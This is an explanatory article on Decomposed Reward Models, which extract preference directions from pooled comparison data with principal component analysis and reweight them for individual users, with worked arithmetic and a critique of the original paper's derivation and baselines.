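# Decomposed Reward Models: finding preference directions with principal component analysis and combining them for each user

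## Background: one reward score for people who disagree

Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs) score a language model's answers differently for different users, whereas most chatbot training uses a single score for everybody. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the technique. The paper's eight authors, from Rice University, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, Cambridge and Columbia, released it in February 2025 and published it that July in the Findings of ACL 2025, a companion volume to the annual conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The technique starts from a large set of comparisons, each marking the better of two answers, and splits the preferences in them into many separate directions. A few comparisons from a new user then determine how much each direction counts for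 that person.

### Reward models

Because there is no formula for a good answer, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on human judgements. Labellers read a prompt with two responses and pick the one they like better. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form a preference pair. As *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes, developers then train a copy of the original language model on many such pairs until it can predict which of two texts people are likely to prefer. This copy, called the reward model, gives each response a score. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that its responses score higher, which also passes on any bias in the reward model.

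The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If response A has score a and response B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because only the difference matters. Training minimises the average of −log P over all the pairs, which makes the labellers' choices as probable as possible. In the example, this penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B.

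A probability of 0.73 can mean that every labeller chooses A about 73% of the time, or that 73% of labellers always prefer A and the other 27% always prefer B. The formula treats these cases alike, so a standard reward model cannot tell them apart. Disagreement is common. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates between human annotators as low as about 65%. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, and some comes from people wanting different things.

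### A preference as a direction

Most of a reward model's network serves to turn a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, the embedding φ(x,y). The list has 2,048 entries for Google's small model Gemma-2B and 4,096 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The last layer is usually linear. It multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x,y) = w · φ(x,y)

The list of weights, w, is called the head, and the rest of the network is called the backbone. Researchers can freeze the backbone while they change the head.

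Under Bradley–Terry only the difference between two scores counts, and with a linear head that difference simplifies:

w · φ(x, chosen) − w · φ(x, rejected) = w · z

Here z is the embedding difference, the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. Once the backbone is fixed, z is all the head uses from a preference pair. The head ranks the pair correctly when w · z is positive, meaning that w and z point in broadly the same direction. Luo and colleagues therefore treat a preference as a direction in the embedding space.

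In a toy example with two-entry embeddings, the chosen response has the embedding (3, 1) and the rejected one has (1, 2), so z = (2, −1). The head w = (1, 0) gives w · z = 2, so it ranks the pair correctly and assigns a probability of 0.88 to the labeller's choice. The head w = (0, 1) gives −1, so it ranks the pair wrongly and assigns that choice a probability of 0.27. Both heads use the same backbone, so changing the head is enough to represent a person with different tastes.

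### Two users who want opposite things

Ana likes short answers and Ben likes long ones. Both see the same two responses to the same prompt. Ana's choice gives an embedding difference z (short minus long), and Ben's gives −z. If a head w gives Ana's pair the value m = w · z, it gives Ben's pair −m. When m is positive, the head predicts Ana's choice correctly and Ben's incorrectly, and when m is negative, the reverse is true. A single head therefore gets exactly half the choices right on pairs like this, whatever its weights.

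With one Ana and one Ben, the total training penalty is log(1 + exp(−m)) + log(1 + exp(m)), which is smallest at m = 0. The head then gives the two responses equal scores, which helps neither user. If seven users in ten are like Ana, the minimum moves to m = log(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85. The model then assigns the short answer a probability of 0.7, which is accurate for the population as a whole, but it always ranks the short answer first, which is the wrong order for three users in ten. Training on more comparisons of the same kind would not change this.

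Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, compared a model shared by all users with one that has separate weights for each user, using a collection of summaries of Reddit posts. In the version they used, the labels are based on length, with a majority group preferring longer summaries and a minority preferring shorter ones. The shared model predicted 58.9% of the choices correctly, and the model with separate weights predicted 92.8%. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, created 60 artificial users who made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs. A single direction fitted to the whole population scored 52% on new pairs, barely above chance, while each user's own direction scored 91%.

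The experimenters built the conflict into both populations, so the results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how often real people are opposed in this way. On two datasets of real people's choices, Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable gain from adding per-user terms to a shared direction.

### Three ways to represent the disagreement

One remedy is to rate each quality of a response separately. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, ArmoRM, on 19 rated objectives from eight datasets, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A linear layer on a frozen backbone predicts the ratings, and a small gating network weights the objectives according to the prompt. Named objectives make the score easy to interpret, but such ratings are expensive to collect from people, and Luo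 and colleagues warn that labels from GPT models can introduce biases. Another approach uses plain comparisons and records who made each one. PAL learns a few prototype preferences and describes each user as a mixture of them. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) learn a shared basis of reward functions and a weight vector for each user, so adding a user requires only a new weight vector. Meta Reward Modeling, proposed by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) in *One Adapts to Any*, also learns the starting point for those weights and gives extra emphasis to users whom the model fits badly. All three methods need comparisons grouped by person. DRMs belong to a family of methods that need neither ratings nor annotators' identities, and extract several components from comparisons pooled across people. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized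 Crowd Feedback*, have since applied the idea to simulated driving and robot tasks, for settings where annotators' identities are missing or anonymised.

Luo and colleagues ask, "Can we infer multidimensional human preferences directly from large-scale binary comparisons?" There is reason to doubt this, because a binary choice carries only one bit of information, which response won, and that bit fixes only the sign of z. The thousands of numbers in z come from the backbone's embeddings of the two texts. If many dimensions of preference can be recovered from such data, the embeddings must already contain them.

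### Principal component analysis

Decomposed Reward Models use principal component analysis (PCA), a method that dates from 1901. PCA finds a new set of perpendicular axes for the data and orders them by how widely the data points spread along each. Four points with two measurements each are enough to show the steps: (5, 4), (4, 5), (1, 2) and (2, 1).

The first step is to centre the four points by subtracting their average, (3, 3), which leaves (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). This moves the cloud to the origin without changing its shape.

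We next compute the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each measurement varies and how much the two vary together. The average square of the first measurement is (4 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 4 = 2.5, and the average square of the second is also 2.5. The average product of the two is 2, so Σ has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5).

The new axes are the eigenvectors of Σ, the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. In symbols, Σv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying Σ by (1, 1) gives (4.5, 4.5), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the other eigenvalue is 0.5. Scaled to length one, these two vectors are the principal components. Each eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along its component. The total variance is 5, and the first component explains 90% of it, so keeping only each point's position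 along (1, 1) would lose 10%. With 2,048 measurements, the same procedure gives 2,048 components. Since they span the whole space, any direction is a weighted sum of them.

The sign of a component is arbitrary. The vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1) satisfy the eigenvector equation equally well, and software may return either. The sign doesn't matter for describing spread, but it matters for preferences because −w wrongly ranks every pair that a head w ranks correctly. If w favours short answers, it suits Ana, and −w suits Ben. Luo and colleagues apply PCA to embedding differences and use each component as a head. They therefore keep both w and −w, as Kalra and colleagues later do.

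### What the two benchmarks contain

Luo and colleagues tested DRMs on two public collections of preference pairs, RewardBench and Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). A model's score on either is the share of pairs in which it ranks the chosen response above the rejected one, so guessing gives 50%.

The main part of RewardBench, which Lambert and colleagues released in 2024, has 2,985 pairs in four categories.

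| Category | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or rated lower |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Often looks good but answers a slightly different request |
| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds dangerous | Complies with the harmful request, or refuses the harmless one |
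| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code or a reference solution in mathematics | Code with a bug or an incorrect solution |

The labels mostly follow from how the team built the pairs. For example, working code is labelled better than the same code with a bug. People then checked the pairs and removed unsuitable ones, such as those where both answers were wrong. However, according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), GPT-4 determined the right answer for some Chat Hard prompts, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. The same paper describes RewardBench as no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, which have little room left to improve on it. RewardBench's successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on average.

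A more basic limitation for studying diverse preferences is that RewardBench doesn't include individual users. Its designers looked for pairs in which one answer is better for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement in the other. A method that adapts to the Safety category has adapted to a kind of task, since the category includes no user like Ben who prefers the opposite answer.

RPR comes closer, because Pitis and colleagues designed it so that the better response depends on a stated criterion. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response focuses on vitamin C and the dish's Canadian origin in the 1960s, and the second on sales and supply chains. The first is better under the criterion "incorporates verified nutritional facts and historical data", while the second is better if the criterion is the economic impact on the food industry. Every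 prompt in the dataset has two criteria that favor opposite responses, so a model that isn't given the criterion can do no better than chance over the full set. UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters, scored 52% without the criterion and 88% with it.

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the criteria and the responses, decided which response better fits each criterion, and filtered out the weaker samples. The final dataset has 10,167 paired samples for training and 1,000 for testing. In a blind check of 100 samples, human judgement matched the labels 97% of the time for short criteria like those above, and 95% for a version that describes a scenario instead. The labels are therefore reliable about which response fits a criterion, but they don't record what any particular person likes.

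Each criterion belongs to one of 40 categories, which GPT-4 also drew up. Luo and colleagues used five: user-friendliness, narrative quality, linguistic creativity, scientific rigour and humour. Each of these has more than 80 test samples, and the other categories had too few. In their tests, each category stands in for a user who cares only about, say, humour. These users differ less sharply than Ana and Ben do, because Pitis and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to pair unrelated criteria and avoid direct opposites. One essay could in principle satisfy both the nutritionist and the economist.

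The RPR prompts may also overlap with the data behind the DRMs. They come from UltraFeedback, a collection with GPT-written labels that is also part of the roughly 550,000 pairs from which Luo and colleagues computed their components. The responses and criteria in RPR are new. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark that appeared more than a year after the DRM paper, builds its pairs from rubrics specific to individual users, with one response that follows the user's rubric and one that violates it.

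## Extracting the directions, and what the mathematics supports

### The procedure

To extract directions, Luo and colleagues need only a collection of preference pairs and a frozen backbone. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the backbone twice for every pair, on the prompt with the chosen response and on the prompt with the rejected one. For about 550,000 pairs, this takes 1.1 million runs.
2. Compute the embedding difference z for each pair. The data now form a table with about 550,000 rows and, for Gemma-2B, 2,048 columns.
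3. Run PCA on this table with the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library.
4. Keep the 50 components with the largest variance and add the negative of each, which makes 100 heads.

The component with the largest variance is head_0. No step uses gradient training, and the costly part is running the backbone.

The pairs come from a public collection called mixture2_and_safe_pku. It includes HH-RLHF, in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT wrote the labels. The "human preferences" in the data therefore come partly from a language model.

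Luo and colleagues used three backbones. Gemma-2B-RM and Llama3-8B-RM were already reward models, while gemma-2-9b-it is a language model tuned to follow instructions. The Hugging Face account Ray2333 hosts what appears to be the same Gemma reward model, since the name and benchmark scores nearly match. According to its model card, the developers trained it with the Bradley–Terry penalty on mixture2_and_safe_pku, which Luo and colleagues later used for PCA. For the Llama model, Ray2333 froze the weights of an earlier reward model and trained only a new linear head on the preference_700K collection. Both reward models had therefore been trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled comparisons before the extraction began.

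Two details of the procedure matter for the mathematics. First, scikit-learn subtracts the average from the data before computing the components. The library's documentation, copied in watex's *Source code for sklearn.decomposition._pca*, describes the input as "centered but not scaled". Sun and van der Schaar (2025) also explicitly subtract the average when they restate the method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, and Hao Sun also co-wrote the DRM paper.

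The full set of 2,048 principal components can express any preference direction, but so can any other 2,048 perpendicular directions, including random ones, so this is no reason to prefer PCA. Luo and colleagues also keep only 50 components, which can't express every direction because they span only a 50-dimensional subspace, and adding their negatives doesn't enlarge it. The case for PCA depends on whether the directions with the most variance are the ones that matter for preferences.

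### The argument for using PCA

Luo and colleagues offer a short derivation to connect the two. It starts from the Bradley–Terry objective for a linear head, which is to make the average of log σ(w · z) as large as possible. Here σ(m) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a score difference of m. They assume that the embedding differences average to zero and that w has length one. They then replace the fixed length with a penalty on long heads:

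J(w) = average of log σ(w · z) − λ|w|²

In this formula λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty, and is not an eigenvalue. At the best w the gradient of J is zero, and the gradient is

average of (1 − σ(w · z)) z − 2λw

When w · z is small, a straight line is a good approximation: 1 − σ(m) ≈ 1/2 + cm, for some constant c. The 1/2 multiplies the average of z, which is zero by assumption, so that term disappears. The rest of the gradient is cΣw − 2λw, where Σ is the covariance matrix. Setting it to zero gives

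Σw = (2λ/c) w

This looks like the equation that defines an eigenvector, which suggests that the head learned from preferences is a principal component. Luo and colleagues call the relationship between the two methods "approximate rather than exact", because PCA maximises variance while preference learning trains the head to rank responses correctly.

### Checking the argument

The derivation never gives a value for c. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, and 1 − σ falls at the same rate, so c = −1/4. (At m = 1 the straight line gives 0.25, and the exact value is 0.27.) Putting this into the last equation gives

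Σw = −8λw

The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are variances, so they can't be negative. Since −8λ is negative, no principal component satisfies this equation. The only solution is w = 0, a head that gives every response the same score.

The approximation isn't to blame, because an exact calculation gives the same result. The logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability splits into two parts:

log σ(m) = m/2 − log(2 cosh(m/2))

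The function cosh(t) is the average of exp(t) and exp(−t). It has the same value for t and −t, and it is smallest at t = 0. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, the two possible penalties, 0.31 and 1.31, are 0.81 − 0.5 and 0.81 + 0.5. The 0.81 comes from the cosh part and is the same whichever response wins, while the label determines the sign of the 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs, the first part becomes w · μ / 2, where μ, the mean difference, is the average of all the z's. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in some pairs changes μ but not the cosh part. So for a linear head on a fixed backbone, labels influence Bradley–Terry training only through μ. Centring the data makes μ zero. Only the cosh part and the length penalty remain, and both are best at w = 0.

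Fixing the length of w at one, as Luo and colleagues do at the start, rules out that solution but creates another problem. For small score differences, the average of log σ(w · z) on centred data is approximately

−0.69 − v/8

where v is the variance of the data along w. Every principal component is a stationary point of this expression, meaning that a slight turn of w makes no difference to first order. In that limited sense the eigenvector equation is right. But the expression is largest when v is smallest. The best head is therefore the component with the least variance, and head_0, which has the most, is the worst. The reason is that a centred dataset has as much total score difference in the wrong direction as in the right one, and the Bradley–Terry penalty for a confident mistake is larger than the gain from an equally confident success.

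Without centring, the term that the derivation dropped comes back, and the gradient condition is μ/2 − Sw/4 − 2λw = 0. Here S is the average of zzᵀ, the table of products of z's entries, before any subtraction. Solving for w gives

w = 2(S + 8λI)⁻¹μ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged. The learned head is the mean difference μ, adjusted so that directions with a large spread count for less. PCA ranks directions by spread, whereas spread appears in this formula only as something to divide by.

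Luo and colleagues did not change the derivation (Equations 2 to 6 of the DRM paper) between their first version of February 2025 and their revision of June 2025. Sun and van der Schaar describe the method but do not re-examine the derivation. No one seems to have published a correction or reply to it.

### What the labels contribute to the components

The same algebra shows how much the components depend on which response people chose. Take a pair with z = (4, 1). The table zzᵀ has rows (16, 4) and (4, 1). If the labeller had chosen the other response, the difference would be (−4, −1), and the table would be identical because the minus signs cancel. S is an average of such tables, so it contains no information about who won. The covariance matrix is

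Σ = S − μμᵀ

and labels enter it only through the subtracted term. Reversing every label in the dataset turns μ into −μ, which leaves μμᵀ unchanged as well. People who always chose the response that the real labellers rejected would produce exactly the same principal components.

Reversing only some of the labels does change μμᵀ. Subtracting μμᵀ reduces the variance along μ by the squared length of μ and leaves the variance in perpendicular directions unchanged. Oddly, then, the more strongly labellers agree on a direction, the more centring lowers that direction's rank among the components.

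For example, four pairs might have embedding differences of (4, 1), (−4, 1), (2, 1) and (−2, 1). The chosen response is always higher by 1 in the second entry, while the gaps in the first entry are larger but favour the chosen response only half the time. Subtracting the mean difference, (0, 1), leaves (4, 0), (−4, 0), (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so the variance is 10 along the first entry and zero along the second.

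| Head | Centred variance | Pairs ranked correctly | Average training penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the first component | 10 | 2 of 4 | 1.57 |
| (0, 1), the last component | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0.31 |

A head that gives every response the same score has a penalty of 0.69, so the first component does worse than using no head, and its negative does no better. Bradley–Terry training finds the useful direction. S has rows (10, 0) and (0, 1), so the formula above gives w = (0, 1) when λ = 1/8. In this two-dimensional example both components could be kept, but a procedure that keeps 50 out of 2,048 would discard a direction with so little variance.

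Suppose the labellers had made the opposite choice in the second and fourth pairs. The differences become (4, 1), (4, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), and (1, 0) ranks all four pairs correctly. S is unchanged, but the mean difference is now (3, 0), so centring reduces the variance along (1, 0) from 10 to 1. This equals the variance along (0, 1), a direction that ranks only half the pairs correctly.

Skipping the centring step would not fully solve the problem, because the first direction of uncentred data does not always account for the mean. *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data* (2023) examines when this common assumption is true. In the original four pairs, the mean points along (0, 1), but the first uncentred direction is still (1, 0) because the spread along the first entry is much larger than the mean.

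Researchers who work on steering vectors have met the same difficulty. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal activations to change its behaviour, and it is often computed from pairs of texts that do and don't show the behaviour. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) consider an ideal case in which every pair differs by exactly the same vector. The mean difference recovers that vector, but PCA can't, because it looks for variation and the differences don't vary. In their tests on seven behaviours with a Llama chat model, the mean difference gave higher accuracy than PCA on all seven, including 90% against 68% for corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction) and 90% against 64% for refusal. These figures don't apply to ranking responses, since the task was to change what a model writes, but the geometric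 point still applies because it concerns only the differences.

*Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) describes a version of PCA that discards the labels recording people's choices by multiplying each difference by +1 or −1 at random before looking for components. In Im and Li's ideal case, this helps PCA find what people agree on. With random signs, the differences average roughly zero, so centring removes almost nothing and all the variance lies along the vector that the pairs share.

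How much this matters for DRMs depends on the length of μ relative to the typical length of z, a comparison Luo and colleagues don't report. If μ is short, the subtraction changes little, and the components are nearly the same as those from unlabelled pairs. A simple control would settle the question by randomly swapping the chosen and rejected responses within the 550,000 pairs, running PCA again and comparing the components. The paper's controls use randomly drawn directions instead, so they don't test this.

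There is still a reasonable case for using these directions. High variance along a direction means that pairs of responses often differ greatly along it, and a method meant to serve users like Ana and Ben needs such directions. A direction that everyone agrees on does little to distinguish users. But principal component analysis would also favour a large difference that nobody cares about, so a component does not establish that anyone has a preference along it.

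### Why the first component works anyway

In practice, head_0 performs about as well as a single head that Luo and colleagues trained on the labels, using the same frozen backbone and the same pairs. The scores below are averages over each benchmark's categories.

| Backbone | Benchmark | Trained single head | head_0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-RM | RewardBench | 73.3% | 73.5% |
| Gemma-2B-RM | RPR | 71.4% | 73.5% |
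| Llama3-8B-RM | RewardBench | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| Llama3-8B-RM | RPR | 85.3% | 83.9% |

No other component scores higher overall than the first, although some do better on single attributes. Luo and colleagues expected this result because they considered the direction with the largest variance the most informative. The calculations above don't support that explanation, since the Bradley–Terry objective doesn't favour directions with larger variance. Still, the first component matches a trained head on two backbones and two benchmarks, which would be unlikely for a direction chosen without regard to preferences.

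The most likely explanation is the backbones' earlier training. When developers train a whole reward model, they adjust the backbone as well as the head. The gradient of the Bradley–Terry objective pushes the chosen response's embedding along w and the rejected response's embedding the opposite way, both in proportion to 1 − σ(w · z). Over hundreds of thousands of pairs, this should stretch the embedding space along w. The two responses end up far apart in some pairs and stay close in others, so the variance along w is large even after centring.

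A second set of four pairs, with differences (6, 1), (6, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1), shows how PCA could then succeed. The chosen response is always higher on the first entry, by 6 in two pairs and by 2 in the others. The mean difference is (4, 0), and the centred variances are 4 and 1. The first component is (1, 0), which ranks every pair correctly. It comes first because the size of this advantage varies more than the second entry does, and PCA would return the same component if all the labels were reversed.

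The published scores fit this account. Ray2333 reports that the Gemma reward model scored 73.7% on RewardBench with its original head, very close to the scores of both the retrained head and head_0. The earlier reward model that supplied the Llama backbone's weights scored 87.0%, and a new linear head on the same frozen weights reached 86.1%, which suggests that the embeddings hold most of what the model had learned about preferences.

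None of this tests the explanation directly. One direct test would be to measure the angle between head_0 and the backbone's original head, which should be small if the explanation is right. Another would be to score head_0 on gemma-2-9b-it, which nobody had trained as a reward model. If head_0's advantage disappeared there, the backbone's training would probably be the source. However, Luo and colleagues give overall scores for head_0 only on the two reward models.

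The signs of the components are arbitrary, so PCA cannot choose between head_0, which ranks 73.5% of pairs correctly, and its negative, which ranks about 26.5% correctly. For a new user, the user's own labelled pairs determine each head's sign and weight. Preference information can therefore enter a DRM through the backbone's training before PCA and through the user's comparisons after it. Even directions with no special connection to preferences might work reasonably well if those comparisons select the right ones, so a fair test has to use the same comparisons to select and weight randomly drawn directions.

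## Weighting the directions for a user, and the benchmark results

Principal component analysis produces the same 100 heads for everyone. To fit them to one person, Luo and colleagues take a few of that person's comparisons, called the adaptation set, and give more weight to the heads that predict them well. Because the heads are linear and share a backbone, their weighted sum is itself a single head, so scoring a response for that person takes no more computation than scoring it with an ordinary reward model.

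### Hypothesis Reweighting

The weighting method is a variant of Hypothesis Reweighting (HyRe). Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, developed it for trained heads. They put 100 small prediction heads on one backbone and trained them all on the same preference data. Each head also had a second network with fixed random weights, so that the heads would fit the training data but disagree on new cases. For a new user, HyRe adds up each head's loss over the adaptation set and gives the head a weight proportional to

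exp(−total loss)

The default loss for comparisons is the 0–1 error, which is 1 for each pair that the head ranks wrongly and 0 otherwise. With five pairs, a head's weight is proportional to 1 if it makes no mistakes, 0.37 if it makes one, and 0.007 if it ranks all five wrongly. Lee and colleagues justify the rule as a form of Bayesian updating, in which each head is a hypothesis about what the user wants. The calculation takes one pass of the user's pairs through the backbone and no gradient steps.

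For DRMs, the loss and weight of a head w are

L(w) = −(average of log σ(w · z) over the adaptation set)

k(w) = exp(−L(w)) / (sum of exp(−L) over all 100 heads)

exp(−L(w)) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the head assigns to the user's choices. It is 0.5 for a head that gives every response the same score, and close to 1 for a head that predicts every choice with near certainty. A head therefore gets at most twice the weight of an uninformative one.

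This formula averages the loss instead of summing it as HyRe does. As the user labels more pairs, HyRe's weights concentrate on a few heads, while the DRM weights settle at fixed values.

The formula also uses log loss, or cross-entropy, whereas Lee and colleagues prefer the 0–1 error for HyRe. They compared the two on three parts of RewardBench, with ten adaptation pairs each. On prompts that a model should refuse, accuracy was 62.3% with log loss and 71.3% with the 0–1 error. The 0–1 error also did better on the other two parts, by about 3 and 2 percentage points. Lee and colleagues attribute this to log loss having no upper limit, which lets one mislabelled pair reduce a good head's weight almost to zero. Averaging softens this effect in DRMs, and Luo and colleagues also normalise the features so that pairs with large values don't dominate. They don't report comparing the two losses.

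It is not entirely clear which loss was used to choose the DRM weights. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with four of the same authors, describes the weights as the result of "accuracy maximization", which suggests the 0–1 error. The calculations below follow the published formula.

### What the weights add up to

Each component appears among the heads twice, as w and as −w, and this makes the formula simpler than it looks. For a single pair, log σ(w · z) − log σ(−w · z) equals w · z. Averaging over the adaptation set gives L(−w) − L(w) = w · μ, where μ is now the user's own mean difference. The ratio of the two weights is therefore

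k(w) / k(−w) = exp(w · μ)

Since the two heads point in opposite directions, their contributions partly cancel. What remains is a net coefficient on w:

k(w) − k(−w) = T × tanh(w · μ / 2)

T is the combined weight of the two heads. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and nearly equals its argument when the argument is near zero.

Suppose there are only two components and Ana has labelled one pair. The pair's embedding difference has a projection of 1.2 on the first component and −0.4 on the second.

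| Component | Projection | Weight of w | Weight of −w | Net coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.384 | 0.116 | 0.268 |
| Second | −0.4 | 0.201 | 0.299 | −0.099 |

The net coefficients have a ratio of about −2.7, close to the projections' ratio of −3, so Ana's personal head points less than 2 degrees away from the embedding difference. If Ben makes the opposite choice on the same pair, every net coefficient changes sign, so Ben's head is exactly the negative of Ana's. The arbitrary signs PCA gave the components no longer matter.

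With several pairs, T also depends on how consistent they are. Two pairs with projections of 3.4 and −1.0 on the first component still average 1.2, so the ratio of the weights is still exp(1.2), or about 3.3. But the net coefficient, before division by the sum over all heads, falls from 0.54 to 0.36 because each head is badly wrong about one of the pairs.

When all the projections are small, T is nearly the same for every component and tanh is nearly a straight line. With 50 components, each component's net coefficient is then about w · μ / 100, so their weighted sum is about one hundredth of μ's projection onto the space they span. Since the factor of 100 doesn't affect rankings, the personal direction is approximately the user's mean difference, minus the part outside that space.

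This result assumes that the normalisation rescales the embedding differences without centring them. If it subtracted their average over the adaptation set, μ would be zero, w and −w would have equal weights, and the personal head would give every response the same score. If the weights instead came from the 0–1 error averaged over the user's pairs, the net coefficient would be T × tanh(a − 1/2), where a is the share of those pairs that w ranks correctly.

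The nearly even weights are less of a problem in a DRM than they would be in HyRe, because an equal mixture in a DRM is zero, so even small differences between the weights determine the whole ranking. Averaging the loss over n pairs is the same as dividing HyRe's total loss by n. Lee and colleagues tested this kind of division, which they called temperature. With 20 adaptation pairs, dividing by 10 lowered HyRe's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.9%, because the heads moved back towards an equal mixture.

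With a strong penalty on the length of w, the previous section's formula for a head trained with ordinary Bradley–Terry reduces to w = μ / (4λ), which points along the mean difference. A DRM's closed-form weights therefore give roughly the same result as heavily penalised training on the user's own pairs, restricted to 50 dimensions.

### Results against a single head and random directions

Luo and colleagues drew 5 adaptation pairs for each RPR category and 15 for each RewardBench category, used them to compute the weights, and measured the resulting head's accuracy on that category. They repeated this with 20 different draws. Their main baseline is the single head trained on the 550,000 pairs, which does not use the adaptation pairs. The random-head controls use the adaptation pairs to weight random directions in the same way as the principal components. These directions are drawn from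 either a uniform or a Gaussian distribution and scaled to length one. The table gives the result for whichever control did better.

| Benchmark | Backbone | Trained single head | Better random-head control | DRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | Gemma-2B-RM | 71.4% | 84.8% | 90.0% |
| RPR | Llama3-8B-RM | 84.4% | 87.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B-RM | 73.3% | 78.7% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench | Llama3-8B-RM | 87.1% | 86.8% | 88.5% |

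(The single-head scores for Llama differ by about a point from those in the earlier comparison with head_0, and the paper doesn't explain why.)

The DRM has the highest average in every row, but its gain over the single head comes from both the information in the user's pairs and the choice of directions. Random directions benefit only from the user's pairs. On RPR, they provide 13.4 of the DRM's 18.6-point gain with Gemma (72%) and 3.1 of its 8.7-point gain with Llama (36%). On RewardBench, they provide two thirds of the gain with Gemma and none of it with Llama. The principal components therefore add 5 to 6 points over random directions on RPR and about 2 to 3 on RewardBench.

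The smallest improvement, on RewardBench with Llama, comes entirely from Chat Hard, where accuracy rises from 68.4% to 75.5%. The DRM scores slightly below the single head in the other three categories. With Gemma, the single head ranks only 46.7% of Chat Hard pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, while the DRM ranks 65.0% correctly. The rejected response in these pairs often looks good, so if a head has learned to reward appearance, reversing part of what it learned can improve accuracy.

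On RPR, the largest gains with Gemma are in humour, from 69.0% to 97.5%, and user-friendliness, from 50.6% to 78.9%. For scientific rigour, the DRM scores 90.7%, the same as the uniform random heads. Results also depend on which pairs the user labels. The standard deviation across draws is 1.7 points for the RPR average but 6.2 points for user-friendliness, so two people with the same taste could get noticeably different reward models from five comparisons each.

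Combining components can work better than using only the best one. Choosing the best component for each RPR category by looking at the test answers would give an average of 87.1% with Gemma, below the DRM's 90.0%, and 94.2% with Llama, slightly above the DRM's 93.1%.

### How fair the controls are

The random-head scores are less certain than they appear in the table. After scaling, Gaussian and uniform vectors should be almost the same kind of random direction in 2,048 dimensions, provided the uniform numbers are centred on zero. Yet on RPR, the uniform heads scored 7.7 points higher than the Gaussian heads with Gemma and 5.2 points lower with Llama. Much of this difference may be due to chance in drawing the heads. The 20 repetitions redraw the adaptation pairs, but the paper doesn't mention redrawing the heads.

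The controls may also lack the negative of each direction, since Luo and colleagues mention adding negatives only for the principal components. If the controls used 100 random heads without their negatives, the weighted sum would include roughly the plain average of the random directions, which has nothing to do with the user. Using 50 random directions with their negatives would cancel this average and make the comparison closer.

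Even with that correction, principal components would have an advantage unrelated to preferences. In 2,048 dimensions, 100 random directions capture on average about 5% of a vector's squared length, so the controls use only a small, noisy part of the user's mean difference. The leading principal components keep as much of the variation between responses as any 50 directions can, so they could do better simply because they discard less.

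Luo and colleagues do not report a baseline that uses the mean difference itself as the head. This baseline would need the same five pairs, but no PCA or training. If it matched the DRM, decomposing the preferences would add nothing to accuracy. If it did worse, restricting the head to 50 dimensions would be useful protection against noise. They also do not report logistic regression on the user's pairs, another natural comparison, which amounts to Bradley–Terry training with a linear head.

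They do compare DRMs with a Shared-Base ensemble, the kind of trained heads that Lee and colleagues designed HyRe for. The ensemble scores almost the same as the single head, with 72.1% on RPR and 74.0% on RewardBench for Gemma, and 83.2% and 87.3% for Llama. The standard deviation of its scores across the 20 adaptation sets is 0.000 in every category. Luo and colleagues conclude that the trained heads lack diversity. The results fit this conclusion, because reweighting has no effect when all the heads rank the pairs the same way.

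This result is little evidence of how well HyRe works when its heads disagree. In Lee and colleagues' ensemble, a typical head disagreed with the combined prediction on about 19% of RewardBench pairs. Using ten adaptation pairs for each part of the benchmark raised the accuracy of one 2-billion-parameter model from 87.1% with equal weights to 89.7%. The original model scored 88.4% before they added the ensemble. A stronger test of PCA would compare its components with a trained ensemble whose heads still disagreed.

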